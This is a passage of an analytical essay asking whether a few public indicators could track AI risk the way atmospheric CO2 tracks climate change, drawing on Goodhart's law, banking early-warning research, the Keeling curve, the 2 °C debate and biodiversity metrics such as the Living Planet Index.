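# Could a few public indicators track AI risk the way atmospheric CO2 tracks climate change?

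## What a headline indicator is and how to judge one

A headline indicator is one of a few regularly published numbers that stand for a larger problem in public and policy debate. The inflation rate does this for the cost of living, and the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air does it for climate change. Specialists also use a mass of other data that most people never see. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Monitoring framework for the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (2022), which governments adopted to track the state of nature, describes its headline indicators as "a minimum set of high-level indicators" for planning, tracking progress and communication. It notes that they may not cover every part of a goal and adds long lists of optional measures for closer analysis.

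Most headline indicators are proxies, which people measure because they cannot directly measure the quantity that matters. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator as a set of statistics that stands in for "phenomena that are not directly measurable". A proxy is valid to the degree that it tracks what it stands in for. According to the same paper, people who promote indicators have repeatedly started out extremely optimistic that numbers would let society steer itself rationally, then become too pessimistic when social change did not follow.

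Many numbers about artificial intelligence are published, but there is no headline indicator of its risks. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, the investor Chatonsky (2026) contrasted the thermometers, satellites and ice cores of climate science with the lack of anything comparable for AI. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early case for filling this gap. They observed that facial recognition and faked video had surprised governments, although researchers had worked openly on the underlying techniques for well over a decade. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but they had nothing similar for AI.

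Whittlestone and Clark defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating a measurement to show changes. They wanted governments to monitor harms from AI products already in use, progress in research, and the computing power, data and talent that different actors control. Without this, they predicted, the gap between what companies and governments know would widen, lawmakers would react to surprises with hurried rules, and private funders would set up measurement schemes to suit commercial interests. They imagined governments testing what any customer could buy, and expressly did not ask for access to companies' internal work. A government that did only what they proposed would learn little about a system that its developer uses in-house and has not released, and this limit matters more now than it did in 2021.

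### What AI risk depends on

Concern about severe harm centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train them in two main stages. In pretraining, a model gains broad knowledge by learning to predict text from a very large collection of data. It predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and the training software adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the right answer more likely next time. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems or programming jobs, and the software rewards outputs that score well. RL does much to make the model able to use its knowledge to follow instructions and work through long tasks. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this training takes, counted in FLOP.

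Researchers compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. In image recognition, they used ImageNet for years, a collection of photographs that software must label correctly. Benchmarks saturate when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them, and researchers then need a harder test.

"AI risk" is a loose term for at least three kinds of harm, and a number that tracks one well may be useless for the others. Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to do damage, such as breaking into computer networks. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when image software fails in conditions that were missing from its training data. Loss of human control means that AI systems act on aims people did not choose, and people can no longer correct or stop them. Whittlestone and Clark wrote mostly about misuse,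 accidents and bias in products already on the market. Five years later, Chatonsky ranked loss of control above malicious use and job losses.

None of the three depends on capability alone. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software may make computer networks safer if its developer gives it first to the people who maintain that software, and they repair the flaws quickly. The same model makes networks more dangerous if anyone can download it and repairs take months. Its benchmark score is the same in both cases, but the risk also depends on the model's safeguards, how its developer deploys it, and the defenses of the society around it. A measure of capability is therefore not a measure of risk, and the two can even move in opposite directions for a while.

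Capability scores are still informative, especially low ones. A model that cannot do a dangerous thing, even when skilled testers try hard to make it, poses little danger by that route whatever the safeguards. A high score leaves open how much danger the model poses, because that also depends on the safeguards. Whittlestone and Clark suggested getting closer to a measure of risk by comparing progress on ImageNet with progress on harder variants of it, made up of naturally confusing photographs or of cartoons and sculptures. If scores rise faster on the original than on the variants, the software's capability is improving faster than its reliability.

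### Describing, warning and triggering

People want indicators to describe the present, warn of the future, and trigger action, but an indicator that does one of these well may not do the others well. For example, an accurate count of last year's accidents describes what happened but gives little warning of future accidents.

Economists who study banking crises have worked out what a warning requires. In *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (2012), Drehmann and Juselius wanted an early warning indicator (EWI) to give a signal at least one year and at most five years before a crisis. The minimum is needed because officials like to watch a trend for some time before they act, and because the international rules the paper cites give banks a year to comply when regulators raise the capital buffer they must hold against losses. If the signal comes too early, political pressure can wear down a precaution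 before the danger arrives, because booms are popular. The signal should also be steady, since an indicator that keeps switching between alarm and calm gives officials no basis for a decision. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), the version published by the Bank for International Settlements, turns these requirements into statistical criteria.

Drehmann and Juselius tested candidate indicators on 27 economies and 25 crises, using data from the early 1980s on. The gap between a country's ratio of credit to national income and its long-term trend predicted crises consistently well up to five years ahead. The share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments was extremely accurate in the last year before a crisis and steadily less so at longer range. Economic growth, the best known of the indicators they tested, was unreliable at every range.

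To act on an indicator, policymakers need a threshold. Setting it lower catches more crises but produces more false alarms. In Drehmann and Juselius's model, a crisis has probability *p* and cost *C*, and precautions cost *R* and avert a share *φ* of the damage. With a worthless indicator, a policymaker should take precautions all the time if *R* is less than *p* × *φ* × *C*, and never otherwise. An informative indicator improves on both policies, because the policymaker can take precautions only when the signal passes the threshold. But the best threshold still depends on *p*, *C*, *R* and *φ*, which officials rarely know.

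The difficulty is greater with AI because the gravest harms that people fear from it have no past cases, whereas the banking researchers had 25 crises on which to check their indicators. Without past cases, nobody can fit a threshold statistically. Any threshold for acting on those harms will rest on an argument about how they would come about and a judgment about how many false alarms are tolerable. An indicator can also fail for administrative reasons. Whittlestone and Clark saw a natural risk in their own plan that a government would pay for a measurement body whose results never reach the officials who make the decisions.

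### What pressure does to a measure

Once a number triggers action, people have reasons to move it. The best-known statement of the resulting problem comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England. Central banks had chosen monetary targets based on past statistical relationships, which then broke down. According to the recollection reproduced in *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had targeted. At a 1975 conference in Sydney, he therefore joked in passing that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

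In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell warned that relying more heavily on a quantitative social indicator for decisions exposes it to more "corruption pressures" and makes it more likely to damage the very activity it is supposed to track. Campbell's law is broader than Goodhart's because it covers damage to the activity being measured as well as to the measure. One of Campbell's examples was American police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. Some put off recording complaints until they had solved them, and burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to old crimes, probably including some they had not committed.

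Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four mechanisms that these sayings don't distinguish. The simplest, regressional failure, occurs when a score equals the true quality plus random error, because picking the highest scores also favors errors that raise the score. If quality and error both follow bell curves and each accounts for half of the variation in scores, candidates who score ten points above the mean are, on average, only five points better than the mean. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

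Extremal failure occurs when a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down outside it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In causal failure, the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal, like a teacher who raises grades by altering them. Adversarial failure involves other people pursuing their own aims. The standard example, possibly a legend, is that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them.

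Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional failure as unavoidable, because noise affects every imperfect measure. Extremal failure is a particular worry in AI because the field moves so fast, and a relationship between score and harm that held for last year's models may not hold for much stronger ones. Adversarial failure is likely wherever the companies being measured know the test, build the system that takes it and profit from the result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur.

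### Adding several measures into one

If no single measure is enough, several can be combined into a composite indicator, a single score built by scaling, weighting and adding them up. The standard guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a long dispute over this approach. Supporters value a single score because it attracts the press and, through the press, policymakers, while opponents would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they find the weights arbitrary. The handbook does not settle the dispute, but it calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever statistical method produces them.

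Its running example is the Technology Achievement Index, which the United Nations built from eight measures. The table gives Finland's and Japan's scores on a scale from 0 to 100, followed by two ways of averaging them.

| Measure | Finland | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 19 | 100 |
| Royalties and licence fees | 46 | 24 |
| Internet | 86 | 21 |
| Technology exports | 63 | 100 |
| Telephones | 100 | 100 |
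| Electricity | 100 | 100 |
| Schooling | 82 | 78 |
| University students in science and engineering | 100 | 36 |
| Average with equal weights | 74.5 | 69.9 |
| Average with patents and exports counted twice | 67.8 | 75.9 |

With equal weights, Finland leads by almost five points. Someone who thinks patents and exports matter twice as much as the rest would put Japan ahead by eight points on the same data. The OECD handbook reports a similar shift for South Korea, which ranks fifth with equal weights and second when the weights come from pairwise judgments of which measure matters more.

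Adding indicators together also lets a good result on one offset a bad result on another. That may be acceptable for telephones and patents, but in an average of AI risks, better results on ordinary software errors could mask a sharp rise in the danger from biological weapons. The handbook describes methods that prevent this, but they can require much more computation and are harder to explain.

### Six tests

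Any number that someone proposes as a headline indicator of AI risk has to face six tests.

1. Known link to harm. Someone should be able to set out the steps by which a change in the number makes harm more or less likely, with evidence for each step.

2. Lead time. The number should move early enough for people to act. Lead time often comes at the expense of the link to harm, because the earliest signals lie furthest from the damage.

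3. Comparability between measurers. Two competent groups that measure the same thing should get nearly the same result, or at least be able to explain the difference.

4. Continuity over years. The series should mean the same thing at both ends. The Convention on Biological Diversity asks for regular updates, if possible less than five years apart, and for an institution that maintains the method. For AI, a gap of five years would span several generations of models.

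5. Resistance to gaming. What matters here is who could shift the number without changing the risk, how cheaply they could do it, and whether anyone outside would notice.

6. Clarity to a lay reader. A person with no training should grasp what the number counts and which direction is bad. The OECD handbook observes that neither the public nor policymakers generally read the notes on method, so most of them will know only the figure and the chart.

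## Atmospheric CO2: why the number works and what it did not achieve

The concentration of carbon dioxide (CO2) is the number of CO2 molecules in every million molecules of dry air. In 2025 the global average was 426.8 parts per million (ppm), or 153 percent of the 1750 level, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) figures in EconoTimes' *Global CO2 Concentration Reached 426.8 ppm in 2025, WMO Says* (2026). The longest series of direct measurements comes from an observatory on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. People call the graph of these measurements the Keeling curve, after the chemist who started them.

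### The series at Mauna Loa

Charles David Keeling's early work had little to do with climate. According to a history of the subject by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), his research director, Samuel Epstein, got funding for it by linking it to smog in Los Angeles. In 1954 Epstein applied to a foundation that car and oil companies had set up a year earlier to study smog. Keeling then found that air far from cities and forests had a stable background level of CO2. The Scripps CO2 Program, which continues his measurements, says Keeling learned from this that the Earth might behave with surprising regularity, and that only very accurate measurements would reveal it.

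Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau suggested measuring continuously at the bureau's new station on Mauna Loa. Keeling turned down a job with Wexler and went to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego, but the two stayed in touch. Air & Space Magazine's *The Enduring Climate Legacy of Mauna Loa* describes how Scripps and the federal government came to share the work. Measurements began in March 1958, when the concentration was about 313 ppm. Within a few years the record showed that the level falls each summer as northern plants grow and rises again when they decay, and that each year's average is higher than the last.

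*How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) explains why two scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) trust the readings from Mauna Loa. At 3,400 meters, the observatory samples air that represents a very large area, and its staff calibrate the instruments very often. The volcano leaks some CO2, so staff discard the hours when the readings fluctuate. For decades the observatory used an infrared analyzer, which shone infrared light through a tube of dried air. The more CO2 the air contained, the less light reached the detector. NOAA switched to a laser instrument in 2019.

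Scripps and NOAA have both measured CO2 at Mauna Loa since May 1974, according to NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6*. Tans and Thoning compared independent measurements at the site and put the accuracy at generally better than 0.2 ppm in an earlier version of *How we measure background CO2 levels on Mauna Loa*. Stations elsewhere can compare their results because they calibrate against the same reference gases, which are cylinders of dry air with a known amount of CO2. Keeling kept the world's primary cylinders at Scripps, and NOAA checked its own against them about every three years. NOAA's group took over in 1995, when the WMO made it the central calibration laboratory, according to NOAA's *Standard Reference Gases*.

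The highest monthly average so far came in May 2026. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reports 432.00 ppm from Scripps and 432.3 ppm from NOAA, and both groups found a rise of 1.8 ppm on the year before. Global averages differ a little more. NOAA's figure for 2025 was 425.62 ppm, over 1 ppm below the WMO's, because NOAA uses only remote sites at sea level and excludes Mauna Loa for its height, while the WMO draws on a wider network. The gap is less than 0.3 percent, which is unusually small for two institutions producing a measure separately, and anyone can trace it to a published method.

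### Who pays for it

Funding for CO2 measurement has often run short. In 1963, cuts to the Weather Bureau's budget threatened the young program, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025). Underfunding briefly halted measurement in 1964 and left a gap in the record, according to an essay quoted by CO2.earth, which describes monitoring as "science's Cinderella, unloved and poorly paid".

Ralph Keeling later took over the program from his father. Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* reports that he received around $700,000 a year until the National Science Foundation stopped paying, and that he then cut staff and continued on about half that amount. In July 2013 he appealed to the public for donations and raised roughly $20,000. The philanthropists Eric and Wendy Schmidt later gave $500,000 over five years, according to Nature.

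The most recent threat is to the observatory. Eos reported that the Trump administration's budget proposal for 2026 set NOAA's spending on climate research at zero. The proposal would also have closed the site. Scripps would have had to pay to keep its instruments on the peak or move them elsewhere in Hawaii, and KVIA noted that a move would create a break in the record. In *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve*, Morgan and Keeling (2025) warned of the danger to a series of observations spanning two generations. NOAA kept its research office that year, according to Medill News Service, but McKenzie reported for the American Institute of Physics that the 2027 request again proposed abolishing the office and cutting $1.6 billion from the agency's $6.2 billion budget. NOAA was still publishing monthly averages in July 2026.

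If the best-known environmental series in the world has needed private money to survive and still faces closure, a new series on AI could not rely on fame to keep it going. It would need funding that continues when the government changes.

### From concentration to warming

Sunlight warms the ground and the ocean, which give off infrared radiation. CO2 absorbs part of this radiation and sends some of it back down. When the CO2 concentration rises, less energy escapes to space than arrives from the sun, and the planet warms until the two flows balance again. Scientists call the initial change in this balance radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square meter.

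In 1998 the Norwegian physicist Gunnar Myhre and colleagues published a simple formula for the forcing from CO2:

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

*C* is the present concentration, *C₀* is the starting concentration, and ln is the natural logarithm. The concentration was 280 ppm before industrialization and 427 ppm in 2025, so *C*/*C₀* is 1.525 and its logarithm is 0.422. Multiplying by 5.35 gives about 2.26 watts per square meter. The Earth absorbs roughly 240 watts of sunlight per square meter on average, so the extra CO2 has the same initial effect as making the sun nearly 1 percent stronger.

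The formula is logarithmic because the air already blocks almost all radiation at the wavelengths CO2 absorbs best, so additional CO2 acts mostly at neighboring wavelengths, where it absorbs less well. Each doubling therefore adds about the same forcing, 3.7 watts per square meter, whether from 280 to 560 ppm or from 560 to 1,120 ppm.

In 2016 a group that again included Myhre refined the formula to account for the overlap between the wavelengths that CO2 and nitrous oxide absorb, and extended it to much higher concentrations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, also included the quick adjustments that the atmosphere makes before the surface warms. Its 2021 report gives 3.93 watts for a doubling of CO2. On that basis, 427 ppm gives a little under 2.4 watts instead of 2.26, so more than twenty years of corrections have changed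 the result by only about 5 percent.

The second step, from forcing to temperature, is less certain. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of CO2. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was 3 °C, with at least a two-in-three chance that the true value lies between 2.5 and 4 °C. The rise from 280 to 427 ppm is about 0.61 of a doubling. If the concentration stayed at 427 ppm, CO2 alone would eventually warm the planet by about 1.8 °C, or between 1.5 and 2.4 °C across that range. In 2025 the Earth was about 1.43 °C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, according to the WMO's *Earth’s climate swings increasingly out of balance* (2026). This need not match the 1.8 °C figure, because the oceans warm slowly and other pollutants also heat or cool the planet.

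Scientists worked out the main relationship between CO2 and warming decades ago. *Keeling Influence of Mauna Loa*, an essay from Keeling's papers, cites a 1977 study group that expected 4 °C of warming if CO2 quadrupled and 6 °C if it rose eightfold. That is 2 °C per doubling, at the bottom of the 2 to 5 °C range that the IPCC now calls very likely. AI has no comparable formula for converting a model's score into an amount of expected harm with a stated margin of error.

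### Why nobody can fake the reading

CO2 accumulates in the atmosphere because the oceans and land plants absorb only about half of what people release by burning fuel. The concentration is therefore a stock, like the water in a bathtub, and each year's emissions flow into it. Winds mix the gas around the globe, so stations thousands of miles apart show the same trend.

This makes the number very hard to manipulate. A government can understate its emissions, which it calculates itself from fuel and industry statistics, but that doesn't change the concentration measured at Mauna Loa. A false reading from one laboratory would stand out against those from Scripps, NOAA and dozens of stations abroad. The only practical way to lower the true concentration is to emit less CO2 or remove it from the air. Since climate policy aims to do the same things, there is little risk of the problem Goodhart's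 law describes, in which a measure becomes less reliable once it is made a target.

The stock also has a drawback as a guide to policy, because it responds slowly and natural processes change it too. NOAA measured a rise of 2.06 ppm during 2025, well below the past decade's average of 2.5 ppm a year. The smaller rise is not evidence that policy had begun to work, because land and sea absorb more CO2 in some years than in others. The Met Office's *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2027* predicts that El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, will push the next rise toward record levels. Detecting a change in human behavior therefore takes several years of data.

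### What the number leaves out

CO2 is the largest cause of warming but not the only one. NOAA publishes an index of the combined forcing from all long-lived greenhouse gases, set at 1 for 1990. It reached 1.56 in 2025, and CO2 caused 81 percent of the increase, according to the NOAA text reposted in Desdemona Despair's *Another record high for NOAA Annual Greenhouse Gas Index in 2025* (2026). Methane, nitrous oxide and other gases caused the rest. A country that replaces coal with natural gas emits less CO2, but if its pipelines leak enough methane, the switch may do little to limit warming for years.

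Combining greenhouse gases into one figure requires deciding how much weight to give each gas, a problem that every composite indicator has. The usual method converts each gas into the amount of CO2 that would have the same warming effect over 100 years. Williams and Eggleston (2017), in *Using indicators to explain our changing climate to policymakers and the public*, report that some governments question this method because methane has a strong effect that fades over decades, while CO2 lasts for centuries. Methane would count for far more over 20 years. Williams and Eggleston therefore thought it more transparent to show CO2 alone, with other gases as secondary figures.

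Fine particles in polluted air, called aerosols, cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and making clouds brighter. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was that they cancel about 1.1 watts per square meter of forcing, roughly half of the amount from CO2. Cleaning the air saves lives but also removes some of this cooling, without changing the CO2 reading.

The concentration also doesn't show who gets hurt, since it is nearly the same over a city with flood defenses as over one without. Local damage is hard to put into a global number. Williams and Eggleston, for example, rejected average world rainfall as an indicator because changes vary so much from place to place that no clear signal would emerge.

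### How educated people misread it

Even a perfect measurement can mislead people who don't understand what kind of quantity it is. Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested this on 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students read a short description of the climate system, based on an IPCC summary for policymakers. They then saw a graph in which the concentration of CO2 gradually rose to 400 ppm or fell to 340 ppm, depending on the version, and leveled off by 2100. They had to sketch the paths of emissions and natural removal that would produce that result.

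The task required no calculus. At the time, people were putting CO2 into the air about twice as fast as natural processes removed it. For the level to stop rising, emissions had to fall until they equaled removal, just as a bathtub stops filling only when the tap runs no faster than the drain. Yet 84 percent of the students drew paths that broke this rule. Nearly two-thirds drew emissions staying above removal while the concentration held steady. Many seem to have copied the shape of the concentration curve, drawing emissions that leveled off when the concentration did.

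Sterman and Booth Sweeney argue that this mistake supports a policy of waiting to see how bad the damage gets, because people who make it think they can stop the rise quickly. The study had students sketch curves in a classroom, so it doesn't show how much the error affects voting or policymaking. But these students had more scientific training than most voters and politicians. Everybody can see that the CO2 reading is going up and that this is bad, but it is much less obvious how much must change to stop it.

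### One limit or several vital signs

Climate negotiators chose temperature, rather than CO2 concentration, as their main target. A German government advisory council proposed a limit of 2 °C above the preindustrial level in 1995, the European Union adopted it in 2005, and a United Nations conference in Cancún recognized it in 2010. In October 2014 the political scientist David Victor and the astrophysicist Charles Kennel argued in the journal *Nature* that governments should drop the 2 °C limit.

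Victor and Kennel wrote that surface temperature had barely risen for 16 years, although heat was still building up in the oceans. They considered the 2C limit effectively out of reach and objected that it gave no government a task. In the University of California's news release, *'Ditch the 2C warming goal'* (2014), Kennel complained that diplomats who bargain over a temperature "do not know what they are signing up to". He and Victor wanted a set of "vital signs" instead, including ocean heat, temperatures near the poles, a measure of extreme events and greenhouse gas concentrations.

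In *Limiting global warming to 2 °C*, the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2014) replied that natural swings in the annual temperature are typically under 0.1 °C, far too small to matter for a limit of 2 °C. An index of extreme events would be much more erratic. He saw no clear connection between heat in the deep ocean and the risks to people on land. Temperature suited a single goal because it follows closely from radiative forcing and most of the damage depends on it.

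Rahmstorf also explained why he would not set the limit as a concentration, such as 450 ppm. At the time, estimates of climate sensitivity ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 °C, so a limit in ppm could turn out too loose or too strict as the science improved, and governments would have to renegotiate it. With a temperature limit, only the path of emissions would need adjusting.

Victor answered at length in The New York Times in 2014. He pointed out that neither central banks nor trade officials rely on a single indicator. In his experience with development goals, targets change behavior when they use quantities that respond to human action within a few years. Temperature comes late in a chain that runs from policies to emissions, concentrations, warming and finally damage, and each step adds uncertainty. He thought another critic, Michael Oppenheimer, had summarized the disagreement best, and quoted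 him as saying that temperature is only probabilistically related to emissions, and concentration is only probabilistically related to damage. Indicators closer to the harm are further from what governments control.

Pidcock (2014) asked other scientists for their views in *Scientists weigh in on 2C target for curbing global warming* and found that they mostly sided with Rahmstorf. Thomas Stocker, then a co-chair of the IPCC, agreed that the limit was oversimplified but valued it because it was easy to understand. Reto Knutti admitted that no scientific threshold separates safe from dangerous warming and that choosing one takes value judgments. He still wanted an anchor for the talks, and warned that a debate over many new indicators was "the perfect recipe to delay the climate negotiations even further".

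Victor and Kennel relied partly on the apparent pause in warming, and that part of their case is much weaker now, since the eleven years from 2015 to 2025 were the warmest on record. Their point about what governments can control has held up better. The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept a temperature goal and tightened it to "well below" 2 °C, with efforts toward 1.5 °C, but let each country write its own plan for emissions.

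A list of vital signs did appear, but it described the climate rather than setting targets. Specialists already tracked 54 "essential climate variables", far too many for the public, while news reports often used surface temperature alone. The WMO wanted something in between. *Headline Indicators for Global Climate Monitoring* (Trewin, Cazenave and colleagues, 2021) describes the seven indicators that the WMO settled on in 2018. Each had to be relevant, timely and calculated from sound data by a published method, and together they had to represent the whole climate system. In March 2026 the WMO first reported an eighth indicator, the Earth's energy imbalance, which is the difference between incoming and outgoing energy.

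| Indicator | Latest reading from the WMO |
|---|---|
| CO2 concentration | 426.8 ppm in 2025 |
| Surface temperature | About 1.43 °C above 1850–1900 in 2025 |
| Ocean heat | Highest in 2025 since records began in 1960 |
| Sea level | About 11 cm higher in 2025 than in 1993 |
| Ocean acidity | Surface pH has fallen over the past 41 years |
| Glaciers | Loss in 2024/25 among the five worst years since 1950 |
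| Sea ice | In 2025, Arctic lowest or second lowest since 1979; Antarctic third lowest |
| Energy imbalance | Highest in 2025 since records began in 1960 |

The eight indicators differ in quality. Trewin and colleagues found that temperature data arrive within weeks and reach back to the nineteenth century, while ocean acidity rests on few observations and glacier figures come a year or more late. In 2017 Williams and Eggleston considered the energy imbalance scientifically better than surface temperature but too hard for most people to interpret. It was added later, which shows that even a short list tends to grow. All eight describe one physical system in which extra heat drives most of the changes, so they move broadly together over decades. The harms grouped under AI risk have no such common cause, so there is less reason to expect a handful of AI indicators to move together.

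### What the number did for policy

Before 1958 many scientists assumed that the oceans would take up nearly all the CO2 from burning fuel, and measurements were too rough to show otherwise. The first few years of the Keeling curve, measured at Mauna Loa, left no reasonable doubt that the gas was accumulating in the atmosphere. In 1992 governments agreed on a climate treaty whose stated objective was to stabilize greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but the treaty gave no figure for that level.

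Emissions kept rising. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, estimates that fossil fuels emitted about 23 billion tonnes of CO2 in 1990 and about 38 billion in 2025. The atmospheric concentration rose by about 1.6 ppm a year in the 1980s and by 2.5 ppm a year between 2016 and 2025. By that later period, the link between CO2 and warming had been in the scientific literature for decades, and the annual concentration figure had become routine news.

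Things might have gone worse without the CO2 series. It gave scientists a firm base for their warnings, and some countries have cut their emissions substantially since 1990, but nobody can rerun those decades without it to measure its effect. The history does show that an accurate, public and undisputed number does not guarantee that governments will act on the scale of the problem. Even when the concentration is known to a fraction of a part per million, cutting emissions still costs particular industries and voters money now, while the benefit comes later and is spread over the whole world.

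No treaty requires anyone to act when atmospheric CO2 passes 400 or 450 ppm, and the concentration cannot be divided into national shares for which individual countries could be held responsible. When governments accepted binding commitments in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, they promised percentage cuts in their own emissions, which they calculate from their own statistics.

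## Biodiversity: a field that looked for its own single number

Biodiversity is the variety of life, from the genes within a species to whole ecosystems. Many conservationists have wanted a goal for it as simple as 2 °C. In 2010 the governments in the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) adopted the 20 Aichi targets for the following decade. By 2020 only four showed good progress, according to Gregory, who ran monitoring science at the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British charity. He blamed part of the failure on ambiguous targets and on nature's low profile in politics compared with economics or health.

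### Twenty extinctions a year

*A biodiversity target based on species extinctions* (Rounsevell, Harfoot and colleagues, 2020), which Gregory co-wrote, is the best-known proposal for a single target. It suggested that governments keep extinctions of known species below 20 a year for the next century, counting fungi, plants and animals on land and in water. The figure is a tolerable rate of 10 extinctions a year per million species, multiplied by the roughly 2 million species that scientists have described.

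Extinction is easy to understand and irreversible. The target also concerns nature itself, whereas a rival target, protecting half of the Earth's surface, concerns a means of saving it. But a count of extinctions gives almost no warning. The passenger pigeon lived in North America in enormous flocks until hunting and habitat loss destroyed them within decades. The last known bird died in captivity in 1914. A count of extinctions would have stayed at zero throughout the collapse and risen by one only when it was too late to act.

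Gregory conceded that extinctions are hard to identify as they happen, and suggested tracking the number of critically endangered species in the meantime. He also noted that some countries have far more threatened species than others, and that some endanger species abroad through what they consume. A government therefore can't work out its share from a global limit of 20.

### The case for several goals

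Andy Purvis, a biologist at the Natural History Museum in London, had argued against a single target a few months earlier. Future Earth's *Biodiversity Needs More Than One Target* (2020) reports his warning to a Davos conference that treating biodiversity like climate change could be dangerous. Purvis (2020) argued in *A single apex target for biodiversity would be bad news* that one target cannot achieve both conserving nature for its own sake and conserving it for what it does for people.

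The two aims call for different work. Farmers need large numbers of common insects near their fields, and a country could lose most of its bees without losing any bee species. Saving the last few hundred birds on a remote island may prevent an extinction but does nothing for crops or flood protection.

Díaz, Zafra-Calvo and colleagues, including Purvis, added in *Set ambitious goals for biodiversity and sustainability* (2020) that people can game a single metric, and that funds would go to whatever improved the number, regardless of the effect on the rest of nature. Under an extinction target, for example, a government could keep small populations of many species alive in reserves while clearing the forests around them. *Proposed species extinction target fails to capture the diversity in biodiversity*, a published reply to Rounsevell's group, called the target retrograde and argued that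 a positive goal would win more support than a limit on losses.

Purvis and his colleagues have the stronger argument about measurement. A limit on temperature also limits most climate damage, but a limit on extinctions would not do the same for damage from biodiversity loss, because crops can fail and fisheries can collapse long before a species disappears. Their political argument is weaker. Rounsevell and colleagues never proposed that the extinction target replace all the others. They wanted one prominent goal to lead a larger set, and the Aichi decade had just shown that 20 goals of equal rank can fail too. Governments never adopted such a headline target, so it is unknown whether one would have drawn attention to the other goals or away from them.

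### How the Living Planet Index works

The press already favored one number, the Living Planet Index, which tracks populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. The Zoological Society of London manages the index with the conservation organization WWF. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) puts the average decline in the index's populations between 1970 and 2022 at 73 percent.

1. Researchers collect repeated measurements of single populations, such as the number of seals on one beach or nests in one wood.

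2. Software fits a line or curve through each series to fill in the missing years. For each year it then takes the logarithm of the population's size divided by its size the year before.

3. It averages these logarithms over all populations of a species, and then over all species of the same broad group in the same region. Each species has an equal say within its group, whether it has a hundred members or a hundred million.

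4. It averages the groups and regions, giving more weight to those with more species. Otherwise the well-studied birds and mammals of Europe and North America would dominate.

5. It turns the yearly averages back into ratios and multiplies them together, starting from 1 in 1970. A value of 0.27 in 2022 is a decline of 73 percent.

Averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean, in which a halving and a doubling cancel out. This is a sensible way to combine rhinoceros and herring populations, since a simple total would be almost entirely fish. However, the result is an average of proportional changes, not the share of animals lost.

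Suppose that an index follows 100 populations of different species, all with equal weight. Over some period 98 of them stay the same and two fall to one ten-thousandth of their original size. On a scale of powers of ten, the logarithm of one ten-thousandth is −4, and for an unchanged population it is 0. The average is:

(98 × 0 + 2 × (−4)) / 100 = −0.08

Ten to the power of −0.08 is 0.83, so the index drops by about 17 percent, although 98 percent of the populations are unchanged. If every population began with 10,000 animals, the total fell from 1,000,000 to 980,002, a loss of 2 percent. If the two that collapsed had instead begun with 10 million animals each, the sample would have lost about 95 percent of its animals, and the index would still have dropped by 17 percent.

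News reports regularly misreport the index's average decline as a loss of animals. Genetic Literacy Project's *68% decline in animal populations?* (2023) collects examples, including a Guardian headline that humanity had "wiped out 60% of animal populations since 1970". Our World in Data's *The 2024 Living Planet Index reports a 73% average decline* (2024) also warned that people often misunderstand the figures. RTÉ's *Wildlife populations plunge 73% since 1970, says WWF* explains that the index doesn't count individual animals, but still gives a figure of 95 percent for "animal population loss" in Latin America and the Caribbean.

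The headline figures of 60, 68, 69 and 73 percent don't form a time series either. ZSL adds new populations for each edition and recalculates the whole curve back to 1970, so part of any difference between editions comes from the change in the sample.

### How few populations drive the figure

Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues tested how much the result depends on extreme cases in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines* (2020). The 14,700 populations they used from the index's database showed an average decline of more than 50 percent since 1970. That average turned into slight growth when they removed the 354 populations with the steepest declines, 2.4 percent of the total, and deepened to a 71 percent decline when they instead removed the same share of the fastest-growing populations.

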